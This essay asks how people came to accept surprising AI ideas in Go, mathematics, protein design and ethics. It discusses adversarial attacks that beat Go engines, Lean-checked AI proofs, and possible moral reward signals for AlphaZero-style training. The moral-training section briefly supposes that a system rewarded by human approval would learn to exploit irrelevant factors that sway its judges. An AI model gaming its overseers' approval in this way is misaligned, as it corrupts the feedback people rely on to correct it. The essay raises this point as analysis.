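Each repair stopped the attack it was designed for, and the first two made new attacks harder. None stopped a new variation, although people see little difference between the variations and find them no harder to defend against. KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suspected that it had therefore learned a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. For the third repair, the researchers tested this idea by training an engine with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The engine reached roughly the level of top professionals but had the same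 weakness. The training method is therefore a likely cause, because an engine that only plays itself rarely meets an opponent that tries to build such a ring.

Ladders are another known gap besides the ring. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions that the engine ELF OpenGo often mishandled these zigzag chases, which teachers show to beginners. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

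These results do not give players much reason to doubt the engines' openings. An engine's record is evidence about the kinds of position that produced it, and normal openings come up all the time in its training games, while large rings almost never do. But KataGo had been public since 2019, enthusiasts and professionals studied it every day, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Years of ordinary use had tested the engine mainly in positions where it was already strong.

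### Why a second opinion may not help

Players and researchers often compare engines, which can catch errors that arise by chance in one engine's training. Cerioli and colleagues, for instance, built a measure of tension from KataGo's predictions of who would own each part of the board, after checking those predictions against Leela Zero's.

How much a second engine adds depends on whether the two engines misjudge the same positions. Suppose each misjudges one position in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one position in 10,000. If they misjudge the same positions, both will be wrong about one in 100, and checking with the second engine adds nothing.

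Wang and colleagues report that people used the ring flaw to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt as well as KataGo. Their attacking program, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without any adjustment. Different teams built these engines, but they all seem to have used much the same method.

An independent check is a way to find out whether a judge is right without relying on judgements of the same kind. Another engine of the same type therefore can't serve as one, but a finished game can, because counting the points does not depend on any engine's opinion of the moves. This is how people discovered the ring attack.

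Agreement also came too late to explain much. Professionals' openings were already improving in 2017, when they had few strong engines to compare.

### Trust came first

When DeepMind's AlphaGo played move 37, nobody in the commentary rooms could see what was good about it. Fan Hui, a judge at the match, recalled thinking that humans never play such a move because it is bad, although "we don't know why". After the game, when AlphaGo's strength was no longer in doubt, he praised the way the move had made all the earlier stones work together.

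Accepting a move first and explaining it afterwards is risky, because a player who already believes the move is brilliant can usually find something to admire in it. By the fourth game, commentators were giving AlphaGo's real blunders the benefit of the doubt.

Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, points out that the match required little trust, because the person who placed AlphaGo's stones had no power to refuse a move. Simpson suspects that the people watching would have rejected move 37 even if an AI had recommended it to them. If AlphaGo had been an adviser instead of a player, the move might never have been played.

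He compares this with the situation of a military commander who must decide whether to trust an AI system's recommendation or her own judgment. The recommendation's risks are obvious and its benefits are hard to see. If she overrules it and things go badly, she can defend herself by the accepted standards of her profession, but she may have thrown away a decisive advantage.

A simple calculation shows why Go players had it easier. Let p be the chance that a strange recommendation is in fact good, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Following it pays on average when

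p > L / (G + L)

A player at home who tries an odd opening risks one practice game, and if the opening is good, it may be useful in 50 later games. Trying it is worthwhile if the chance that it is good is above 1/51, or about 2%, so even an opening that is probably bad can be worth trying. A commander whose possible loss is nine times the possible gain needs a chance of success above 90%, and she may not get a second attempt.

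The value of p should come from the source's record on similar questions that people could check, rather than from the engine's own confidence, since KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99% in games it was about to lose. AlphaGo Zero, for example, arrived at familiar joseki before it found new ones, and Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver as saying that professionals now study and use the new ones. When a source independently reaches conclusions that people already know to be sound, they have some reason to consider seriously the points where it disagrees with them.

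The evidence from Go suggests that AlphaGo's record first persuaded professionals to take seriously moves they would otherwise have dismissed, and that their play improved once they could query an engine. They seem to have understood why some of the moves were good only after that, and they still do not understand others.

Players who trust an engine's moves without understanding them can run into trouble. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen observe that a player who has memorised a long sequence may not know what to do after the opponent deviates once. Players who understand a position can also tell when to ignore the engine. Anyone who knows how a ring of stones gets captured can reject KataGo's 99% win estimate in that position, and a novice can learn this quickly.

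### How much each condition did

The six conditions below are ranked from most to least important, but the ranking is a judgement. Their effects can't be separated cleanly, because there are only four periods of history to compare and strong engines brought about several of the conditions at nearly the same time.

1. **The chance to try any alternative and see it refuted.** This was the main thing that changed between AlphaGo's victory and the improvement in play. It let players test one move at a time, which a final score does not. It depended on an engine stronger than the player.
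2. **The win condition.** It did not change, so it cannot explain the timing. But engines learned from it, refutations count as refutations only because of it, and it exposed KataGo's blind spot when every available engine was wrong.
3. **The engine's record.** It got players to spend time on moves they would have rejected and made those moves respectable to play. By itself it produced little measurable improvement.
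4. **Shared concepts.** They mattered more for learning than for acceptance. In 1934 both sides had them and still disagreed.
5. **Rivals who gain by adopting first.** Competition spread new moves quickly, in 1933 as well as after 2016, but it spread the 5-5 point along with the 4-4 point.
6. **Agreement between engines.** It arrived after the improvement had begun, and it failed in the one well-studied case where players most needed a warning.

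## What happens where proof or experiment takes the place of winning?

Go and chess players face an opponent and quickly get a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their play. Mathematics and protein design have no opponent or score, yet people in both fields have recently accepted surprising ideas from AI systems. Comparing these fields with Go and chess helps show which parts of a win condition matter for accepting such ideas.

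### A conjecture proved in three days

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture is about the limits of quantum computers, which could factor large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers could have a similar advantage on random inputs, which almost never contain such a pattern.

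PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the question in terms of "looks", the number of times a computer reads its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions. Earlier researchers showed that, after T looks, a quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer that can estimate this polynomial from a few bits can therefore imitate the quantum one.

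The conjecture says that at least one bit must have a substantial effect on the polynomial. The influence of bit i on a polynomial f is

Infᵢ = average over all inputs x of (f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))²

PSI's example is f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. A bit's influence is the average squared change in f when that bit is flipped. Flipping bit 4 always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of 0.01, and bits 1 and 2 have 0.02 each. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is its degree.

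If they were right, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial and repeat with the simpler polynomial that remains. The bits' influences add up to at most a fixed multiple of d, and each read reduces that total on average. The procedure therefore stops after a number of reads that grows only polynomially with T. By then the polynomial barely varies, so the computer can predict its value for most strings.

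The system ran on a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic and had a complete proof on the third day. It later improved the result twice.

### What the checker settles

PSI's system also wrote the proof in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step against fixed rules, and the program accepted it. This check resembles Tromp-Taylor scoring in AlphaGo Zero's training, since a machine applies the rules regardless of how elegant the argument is.

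An earlier attempt shows why this is useful. In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a proof of the same conjecture, and Aaronson announced it on his blog. His post, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, now opens with an update saying that Paata Ivanishvili had found what looked like a fatal flaw in Lemma 5.3 and that Keller and Klein had retracted the paper. Lean would not have accepted a proof with a gap in one of its lemmas.

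A proof checker such as Lean also makes the source's reputation less important. Go professionals took AlphaGo's strange moves seriously because of its record, but Lean applies the same rules to a proof from an unknown startup as to one from a famous mathematician. Lean also provides an independent check on both the AI that wrote the proof and the experts who read it.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is hard because the same bound must hold however many bits there are. If a careless translation let the bound shrink as the number of bits, n, grew, the statement would be easy to prove. The influences add up to at least 4v, so some bit must have an influence of at least 4v/n. Lean would certify that proof without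 detecting the mistranslation.

A proof of the right statement can contradict nearly everyone's expectations. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications by the school method and roughly n^ω by the best possible one. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that ω is at most about 2.81. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an AI-written proof that it is exactly 9/4. The colleagues' confidence did not affect the answer, just as professionals' low opinion of the early 3-3 invasion in Go did not stop it from winning games.

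### Understanding a proof

Two days after PSI announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, the conjecture's co-author had not yet understood it. He believed the proof anyway because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had read and understood it, as he explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

Those experts included Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan. They were well placed to read the proof because in August they had settled the question for quantum algorithms that read their input in a fixed number of parallel rounds. They sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter exposition for other specialists. They told PSI that the proof extended several existing lines of work and combined them "in a rather magical way". The proof came with no explanation from a human author, but it built on ideas they already knew.

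Experts have found other AI proofs much harder to understand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximate answer is as hard as solving the problem exactly. The proof had a Lean certificate, but the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that nobody seemed to have understood it yet.

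His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career, but she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. When she asked an OpenAI model to state the key properties of one component, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. She called the central construction "alien craziness" and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. These were one expert's impressions on the first evening, so they don't show that the proof is beyond human understanding.

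The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more extreme case. Anthropic's models proved it in November 2026, and *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the formal proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need about 200 days to finish it, and would not necessarily understand the argument by the end.

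*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, describes a long-standing norm in mathematics that authors should understand, verify and take responsibility for their arguments. But an AI system can now produce an argument that the person who requested it can neither follow nor check.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published with three further results on 26 October, calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups of researchers to understand each result. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have together committed $15 million in funding and resources to support mathematicians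 who evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Producing a proof may therefore now take far less time than understanding it.

Go players also accepted moves before they understood them, but they could test each move by playing it. A mathematician who knows only that a theorem is true can use it in further proofs, but doesn't learn the method of proof, which may be more useful than the theorem.

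### Testing proteins in the laboratory

No one can prove on paper that a new protein will work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. Designers try to invent proteins that will bind to a chosen target, then have a laboratory make them and test whether they do.

In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether its general-purpose GPT-6 models could use reasoning and code to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins from the structures of the targets, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates. The company Onava tested 322 candidates,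 of which only 35 (10.9%) bound to their target.

The other 287 had also looked good enough to make. They came from a strong model's reasoning and had passed a specialised program's screening, but nearly nine out of ten candidates failed in the laboratory.

oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives widely varying numbers of successes for the different targets: 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1. If each target received about the same number of designs, the success rates ranged from about 28% to under 2%. This variation also makes it hard to compare the overall rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, because that figure came from a different experiment.

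OpenAI's models did much better when they changed proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound to the target. In another test, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies (66%) still bound. Starting from a known success is easier, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the models would judge an entirely new shape.

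Laboratory tests also allow a source of ideas to be useful without being reliable. At a success rate of 10.9%, a laboratory that tests 26 independent designs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, since 1 − 0.891²⁶ ≈ 0.95. At the lowest rate above, it would need about 190 designs for the same chance. The laboratory can tolerate the failures, as a Go player can when trying odd openings at home.

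Computer benchmarks are weaker evidence than laboratory experiments. On MotifBench, which evaluates designs that must contain a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs from an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But a program scored the designs, so the results have the same weakness as an engine's grades for players who trained with engines. Some of the benchmarks may also reward memorised answers, according to oaoage.

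### What the two fields share with games

| | Go and chess | Mathematics with a proof checker | Protein design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What settles the result | The rules of the game | Fixed rules of proof | A laboratory measurement |
| Can experts' dislike change it? | No | No | No |
| Is there an opponent? | Yes | No | No |
| How quickly does a result come? | Within hours | Minutes to decades, since someone must first find a proof | After a laboratory makes and tests the protein |
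| What does a failed attempt show? | Little about any single move | Usually nothing about whether the statement is true | That this design probably does not bind |
| What does a success leave open? | Which moves deserved the credit | Whether anyone understands the proof, and whether it matters | Whether the protein is specific, stable, effective and safe |

Winning a game, proving a theorem and running an experiment all produce a result that does not depend on whether experts like the idea. Such a result does not seem to require an opponent. Mathematicians and biologists compete for discoveries, but they can show that a proof or protein works without defeating a rival's.

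It takes thousands of games to show that one opening is slightly better than another, but a proof needs to pass a correct checker only once. Where players rely on repeated games, protein designers test large batches of designs. Each batch takes time and money, so they can't examine a design step by step, as a player can examine moves with an engine.

Mathematicians can ask an AI system about its proof, as Moshkovitz did, and check each answer. This is the closest thing they have to exploring a position with KataGo, and it may help them understand these proofs faster than reading alone would.

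### Which theorems matter?

Lean's certification of a proof doesn't show that the result is important, since Lean would also certify a proof that 1,000,003 is odd. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture mattered because people cared about it. Aaronson describes it as one of the last open problems in its field that everyone seemed to regard as centrally important. Graduate students and specialists, some with little interest in quantum computing, had built research programmes around it.

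Part of the case for the conjecture's importance could be checked, because Aaronson and Ambainis had proved that, if true, it would rule out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions on most inputs. But people still had to judge whether such speedups were worth knowing about.

Experts can also disagree about what a correct theorem implies. Aaronson reports that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers on X that the proof meant the end of "quantum supremacy", the idea that quantum computers can do things ordinary computers cannot. Aaronson objected that the theorem rules out one kind of speedup, which he and most of his colleagues had already doubted, and does not affect the quantum method for factoring numbers. He is right about what the theorem covers, but checking the proof cannot settle how disappointing the result should be.

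Judgements of importance usually come from people who know the history of a problem. In an assessment published by OpenAI, the mathematician Noga Alon called the company's AI-written solution to a geometry problem of Paul Erdős an "outstanding achievement". He pointed to how many mathematicians had thought about the problem, how surprising the answer was and how elegantly the proof used tools from another field. Other experts can weigh these reasons, but no rule fixed in advance sets how much each should count.

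The standards are also changing. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026 and concluded that the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work are "evolving rapidly" and that academic incentives must change too, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). They recommended supplementing existing practice with formal proof, guided by subject experts. By mid-October OpenAI's repository listed 719 manuscripts, and mathematicians had to decide which to read first.

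## Is there anything in ethics that could do the work of winning?

People who disagree about euthanasia or eating meat have no final score, proof checker or laboratory test to settle the matter. They can argue, or look for someone whose moral judgement is better than theirs, but it is hard to tell who that would be.

### The credentials problem

Suppose a family can't decide whether to keep a dying parent on a ventilator, and two advisers give opposite answers. If the family can't work out which adviser is right, it doesn't know which one to trust, and if it can, it doesn't need either of them. In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi called this the credentials problem and concluded that non-experts cannot overcome it, even if moral experts exist. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because even someone who has never learned the rules can find out that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

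In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues that a moral expert must know more than the ordinary presumptions against lying and causing harm, which almost everyone knows. Other people must also be justified in relying on her advice, and they may not be, even if she has the knowledge. Cholbi adds that an expert must know the correct moral theory. If that theory is utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, then every moral expert is a utilitarian. A family choosing an adviser would therefore first have to settle the long-standing dispute over which moral theory is correct.

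*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, and the vast majority thought that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They disagreed about what it consists of, and a profession's good opinion of its own training is weak evidence that the training works.

### The forecaster and the moral adviser

The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath (not the McGrath who looked for human concepts in AlphaZero) developed a related argument in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) and in her 2019 book *Moral Knowledge*. It runs roughly as follows:

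1. Treating someone as an expert means accepting their judgement even when it contradicts one's own. This is reasonable only with evidence that they are more reliable.
2. In most fields, people can get this evidence without being experts. Anyone can check a weather forecast by going outside.
3. To find out whether a supposed moral expert is reliable, people have to compare her answers with moral judgements, either their own or someone else's.
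4. Those are judgements of the same kind as hers, so they are not an independent check.
5. People therefore seldom have good grounds for treating anyone as a moral expert, above all when she contradicts them.

McGrath gave other examples in *Sarah McGrath*, an interview for Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. Customers can judge a cobbler by whether the shoes are comfortable and last, and travellers can judge directions by whether they arrive. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Immanuel Kant, give different answers to moral questions, and nobody can check in a similar way which of them is right.

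As a result, the people we credit with an unusually accurate sense of right and wrong tend to be people who agree with us, as McGrath (2023) points out in a summary of the book. A little arithmetic shows when this matters. Suppose Ann answers a proportion p of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and her adviser answers a proportion a correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the proportion of questions on which they agree is

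pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = (1 − p) + a(2p − 1)

If Ann is right more than half the time, she will agree more often with a more accurate adviser. Suppose she is right 70% of the time. She will agree with an adviser who is right 95% of the time on 68% of questions, and with one who is right 70% of the time on 58%. She can therefore rank the two correctly by how often she agrees with them, even though her own judgement is poor.

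But people who grow up in the same society share many of their mistakes. An adviser who shared all of Ann's mistakes would, like her, be right 70% of the time, and would agree with her on every question. Ann would rate this adviser far above one who is right 95% of the time, because she would think the better adviser got nearly a third of the questions wrong. When she and the better adviser disagreed, the adviser would be right about 89% of the time.

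McGrath's 2011 paper presents this difficulty as a puzzle for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If there were moral facts, we would expect some people to know them better than others, and relying on those people should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer, yet it does. In one of her examples, a man thinks eating meat is fine but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is wrong. This seems odd, but it would not seem odd for him to turn left on her advice because she had the better sense of direction.

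McGrath assumes that moral questions have correct answers, and she sees nothing wrong in principle with relying on someone else's. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a different explanation of why moral deference seems strange, which is that deferring to an equal is odd on any subject, as when two people look out of the same window and one asks the other what the weather is like. If this is right, deferring to someone with clearly superior moral judgement would not be odd, but one would first have to identify that person.

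### Settled cases and good reasons

People can at least check a supposed expert against cases they are sure about. Cholbi thinks basic moral knowledge is widely shared, so an adviser who sees nothing wrong with breaking promises for fun fails an easy test. AlphaGo Zero passed a similar test when it found joseki that human players already knew.

This check can expose a bad adviser, but it rarely identifies a good one, because most adults would pass it, as would both Singer and Korsgaard. The list of settled cases also depends on when it is drawn up, so an examiner in 1700 might have failed a candidate for saying that slavery was wrong.

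A longer record would give people more evidence. McGrath suggests that if someone has repeatedly disagreed with me and I have usually come to accept their view after reflection, I have some reason to think they are right where we disagree now. Pierson and Gibert ask whether this favours utilitarians, who were early critics of the treatment of animals and women. McGrath concedes that this is some evidence for utilitarianism, but wants to see the record of rival theories too. She also points out that utilitarian reasoning might recommend killing one healthy patient to give his organs to five others. A fair record has to include that conclusion, which few people have come to accept.

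Another reply is that moral experts can give reasons, so nobody has to trust them blindly. A listener can follow a moral argument, just as they could check a proof, without first deciding whether its author is an expert. Reasons also matter more in ethics than in geography. McGrath observes that we expect people to be able to defend their moral views, and that someone who merely defers to others can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

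Even a formal proof that a conclusion follows from its premises leaves the premises open to dispute, and in ethics people often dispute them. Someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can accept every step of the argument and still decide that a premise must be false. Singer's argument that we owe distant strangers as much as people nearby has led some people to change how they live and others to reject the principle it starts from.

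### The key in the wine cask

David Hume discussed a similar problem about art in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two relatives of Sancho Panza who had a reputation for judging wine. Both tasted wine from a cask and said it was good, apart from a slight taste of leather according to one and of iron according to the other. People laughed at them until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong.

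Hume argues that the two tasters' palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, although it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Each man had detected only part of the truth, so their verdicts seemed to contradict each other before the discovery. A bystander could reasonably have taken this as evidence that neither man knew what he was talking about.

Hume compares general principles in art to the key found in the cask, which proved the wine tasters right. A good critic can point to a principle that a bad critic already accepts in other cases and show that it applies to this one. But these principles come from observing what has pleased people in many countries and ages, so they rest on more judgements of taste, whereas the key was in the cask whatever anyone tasted.

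Hume also asks how to recognise a true judge. He lists good sense, a delicate imagination, practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice, and says that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact. If he is right, we could identify good judges without first knowing which of their verdicts are correct. Singer offers similar criteria for moral experts, including logical ability, knowledge of the main ethical theories, relevant information and time to think. McGrath replies that any attentive student in an introductory course would meet these criteria, and that professors who meet them still disagree.

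Evidence can vindicate parts of a moral view, as the key vindicated the wine tasters. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, said that animals' suffering mattered, and evidence that animals do suffer supports his assumption that they do. But the key settled the argument about the wine because the bystanders already agreed that leather and iron do not belong in it. Someone can accept every fact about how farm animals suffer and still deny that it is wrong to eat them.

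Philosophers dispute what makes moral views right, and the answer determines whether one could be right with no hope of vindication. Hume thought it would take "a very violent effort" to change our judgement of manners, and that someone confident of his moral standard is right to guard it. A person with that attitude would reject a moral counterpart of move 37 and feel justified in doing so.

### What would a moral insight be?

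For a moral realist, a moral insight is a discovery of something that was true before anyone believed it.

Constructivists hold that moral truths follow from the commitments people have as agents who must decide what to do. Korsgaard argues that acting at all commits a person to a version of Kant's test, which asks whether everyone could follow the principle behind an action. Breaking promises whenever it is convenient fails this test, because nobody would rely on promises if everyone did it. Other constructivists think that people have different commitments, so different moral truths apply to them.

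Expressivists hold that calling something wrong expresses disapproval rather than describing a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* gives as one motive for such views that moral judgements seem to move people to act in a way that ordinary factual beliefs do not. An expressivist can still say that some attitudes are better than others, for instance because they rest on fewer factual mistakes.

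| | What a moral insight is | What could count as evidence of it | Could everyone be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Discovering a moral fact | Arguments from secure premises, and agreement among people who reached the same view separately | Yes, and possibly for ever |
| Constructivist | Seeing what one's commitments imply | A chain of reasoning from those commitments that others can check | Yes, if everyone has missed an implication |
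| Expressivist | Reaching an attitude that one endorses as better | The attitude survives fuller information, consistency and hearing from those affected | Yes, judged by attitudes that the speaker endorses |

Constructivists come closest to something like a proof checker, but they disagree about which commitments everyone has. Realists allow the largest gap between what people think and what is true, which opponents of realism try to narrow, according to *Ethics How Hard Can It Be* (2025). Realists can therefore explain most clearly how a universally rejected idea could be right, but they have the hardest time explaining how anyone would find out that it was.

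All three would accept that someone who corrects a factual mistake or removes a contradiction in their moral view has improved it. They disagree mainly about what is left to settle after that.

### AlphaZero with a moral reward

Suppose researchers applied AlphaZero's training loop to moral decisions. The positions would be situations, the moves would be possible choices, and a perfect simulator would show what followed. The researchers would still have to decide what z, the number that recorded each game's result, should be.

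If human approval took the place of winning, each member of a panel could vote +1 or −1 on the outcome, and z would be the average. An idea that 5% of the panel accepts would get 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, so training would teach the system to avoid it. The search could still select an unpopular choice, as AlphaGo's search selected move 37, but only if the panel liked the result. Training would also reward whatever sways the panel. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reviews experiments suggesting that some people's moral judgements respond to morally irrelevant factors, and a strong search would probably learn to exploit those factors.

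Relying on this signal means assuming that the panel's standards are right. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks objects to the related proposal that machines should satisfy human preferences, on the grounds that most people have at times preferred to keep others in subservient roles. Sparks also warns that training machines to predict our moral judgements could lock in the morality of one time and place.

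A measure of how well people's lives go is somewhat like winning, because a policy that everyone expected to do good could score badly. But someone has to choose how to combine people's scores. Suppose one policy gives three people welfare levels of 9, 9 and 1, while another gives them 6 each. The first has the higher total, 19 against 18, but the second is far better for the worst-off person. If the measure leaves that person out, the first policy's lead grows to 18 against 12. Before the measure can be used, its designers must therefore decide that welfare is what matters, whose welfare counts, and whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

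**Coherence of judgements.** People reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. z could reward that fit. Consistency alone is too easy to achieve, since someone can say that every act is permissible without contradiction. The reward must therefore also favour keeping the judgements one started with, so the result depends on what those judgements were.

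Someone in 1750 might believe that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, that enslaved people are among those others, and that slavery is permissible. He would not wish to be enslaved, so these beliefs conflict, and he can resolve the conflict by giving up any one of them. A reward for being consistent while keeping as many beliefs as possible would therefore be the same whether he condemned slavery or denied that enslaved people count.

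McGrath makes the same criticism of reflective equilibrium, using the example of someone who starts from the judgement that we must occasionally kill people at random. That person could reason impeccably and end up with a coherent but unjustified view. Phillips (2020), in a review of *Moral Knowledge*, replies that the method describes how a whole society should deliberate, and that a society whose starting judgements are wrong is unlucky, but its conclusions are not thereby unjustified. This may be a good account of when people are blameless for their moral views, but it gives a society no way to notice that its starting judgements are wrong.

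**Success in cooperation.** Here the system could train through self-play. Suppose two players meet repeatedly and earn 3 points each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat earns 5 and the victim 0. Each player is honest until the other cheats, and cheats from then on. If the chance of another meeting is always δ, honesty pays when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A system trained this way could rediscover that people should keep promises to neighbours, and it would also learn to cheat travellers who are unlikely to return. It would have no reason to be considerate towards infants or animals, who have little to offer in exchange. Slaveholders could cooperate very successfully with each other. The signal assumes that morality exists for the benefit of those who can take part in the bargain.

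The difficulty extends beyond these four signals. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, could establish whether an AI system is ethical. Their example is pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. A utilitarian would endorse the push and a Kantian would forbid it, so a benchmark has to mark one of them wrong. They also argue that such benchmarks assume moral realism without justification. This seems less convincing, because an expressivist could use a benchmark to test whether a system shares certain attitudes.

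Sparks explains the contrast with chess. For someone trying to win, a good move is simply one that makes winning more likely, so it makes no sense to ask whether such a move is really good. But for any moral reward, people can agree that an action scores highly and still ask whether it is right. Such signals can still correct parts of a moral view, though none of them can settle what is right. Welfare measurements can show that a practice hurts people who were thought to be unharmed, and checking for coherence can expose a contradiction.

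### Was the end of slavery progress?

Opposition to slavery is the most familiar case of a moral idea that people once dismissed and now accept. The historian Robert Fogel remarked that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years" (quoted in the Sentience Institute's history of the British campaign). Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and legislated to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how the old view of slavery as a tolerable evil broke down in the 18th and 19th centuries, as Protestant campaigners attacked slavery more and more forcefully and other Protestants defended it in increasingly idealistic terms.

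The fact that people changed their minds doesn't show that they were right to. Suppose a society has opinions on 20 yes-or-no moral questions and each generation reverses one of them at random. Today's generation would agree with its parents on 19 questions. On average, it would agree with people 5 generations ago on about 16, 10 generations ago on between 13 and 14, and 20 generations ago on about 11. To today's generation, the record would look like steady progress towards the truth, although nobody had learned anything.

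Go players' convergence on the engines' moves is better evidence of improvement than convergence in moral views. People judge past morality by the standards of the most recent generation, whereas an engine such as AlphaGo Zero did not get its standard from the latest generation of players.

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson tries to avoid this circle. She proposes judging a change in norms by the process that produced it, not by whether we like the result. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, we have reason to think the new norms are better. She names two such processes, reducing bias and trying out new ways of living ("experiments in living").

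The case for reducing bias begins with the way power distorts judgment. People who benefit from an arrangement are poor judges of it, particularly if they never have to listen to those who suffer from it. Anderson (2015) argues that this is why moral arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, were largely ineffective against American slavery. Arguments can't easily correct a bias that also affects how people weigh them.

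An experiment in living tests a norm by having people live under it. Many people had predicted that emancipation in the British West Indies would end in revenge and massacre, but it did not. In his *Address on the Anniversary of Emancipation in the British West Indies* (1844), Emerson said that the event gave "the immense fortification of a fact" to "ethical abstractions". He was speaking at a celebration and was not a neutral observer, but the prediction had been clear enough to be proved wrong. Like the emptying of Hume's cask, emancipation tested a claim against something people could observe.

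On other points the result depended on what people measured. Encounter Books' *On the British Slave Trade, Abolitionism, and Amnesia* describes how many freed people left the sugar estates to grow their own food on unsettled land. The estates became less productive and profitable, and exports fell, which hurt local society. To a planter this was evidence that free labour had failed, but it is also evidence that many estate workers wanted to leave as soon as they could. Go players know how they will count the points before a game begins, but here the two sides were still arguing about what to count after the result was in.

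*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats that argument as part of the experiment. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour after slavery, and freed people's disputes over the terms shaped how societies came to understand freedom. Anderson holds that experiments are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

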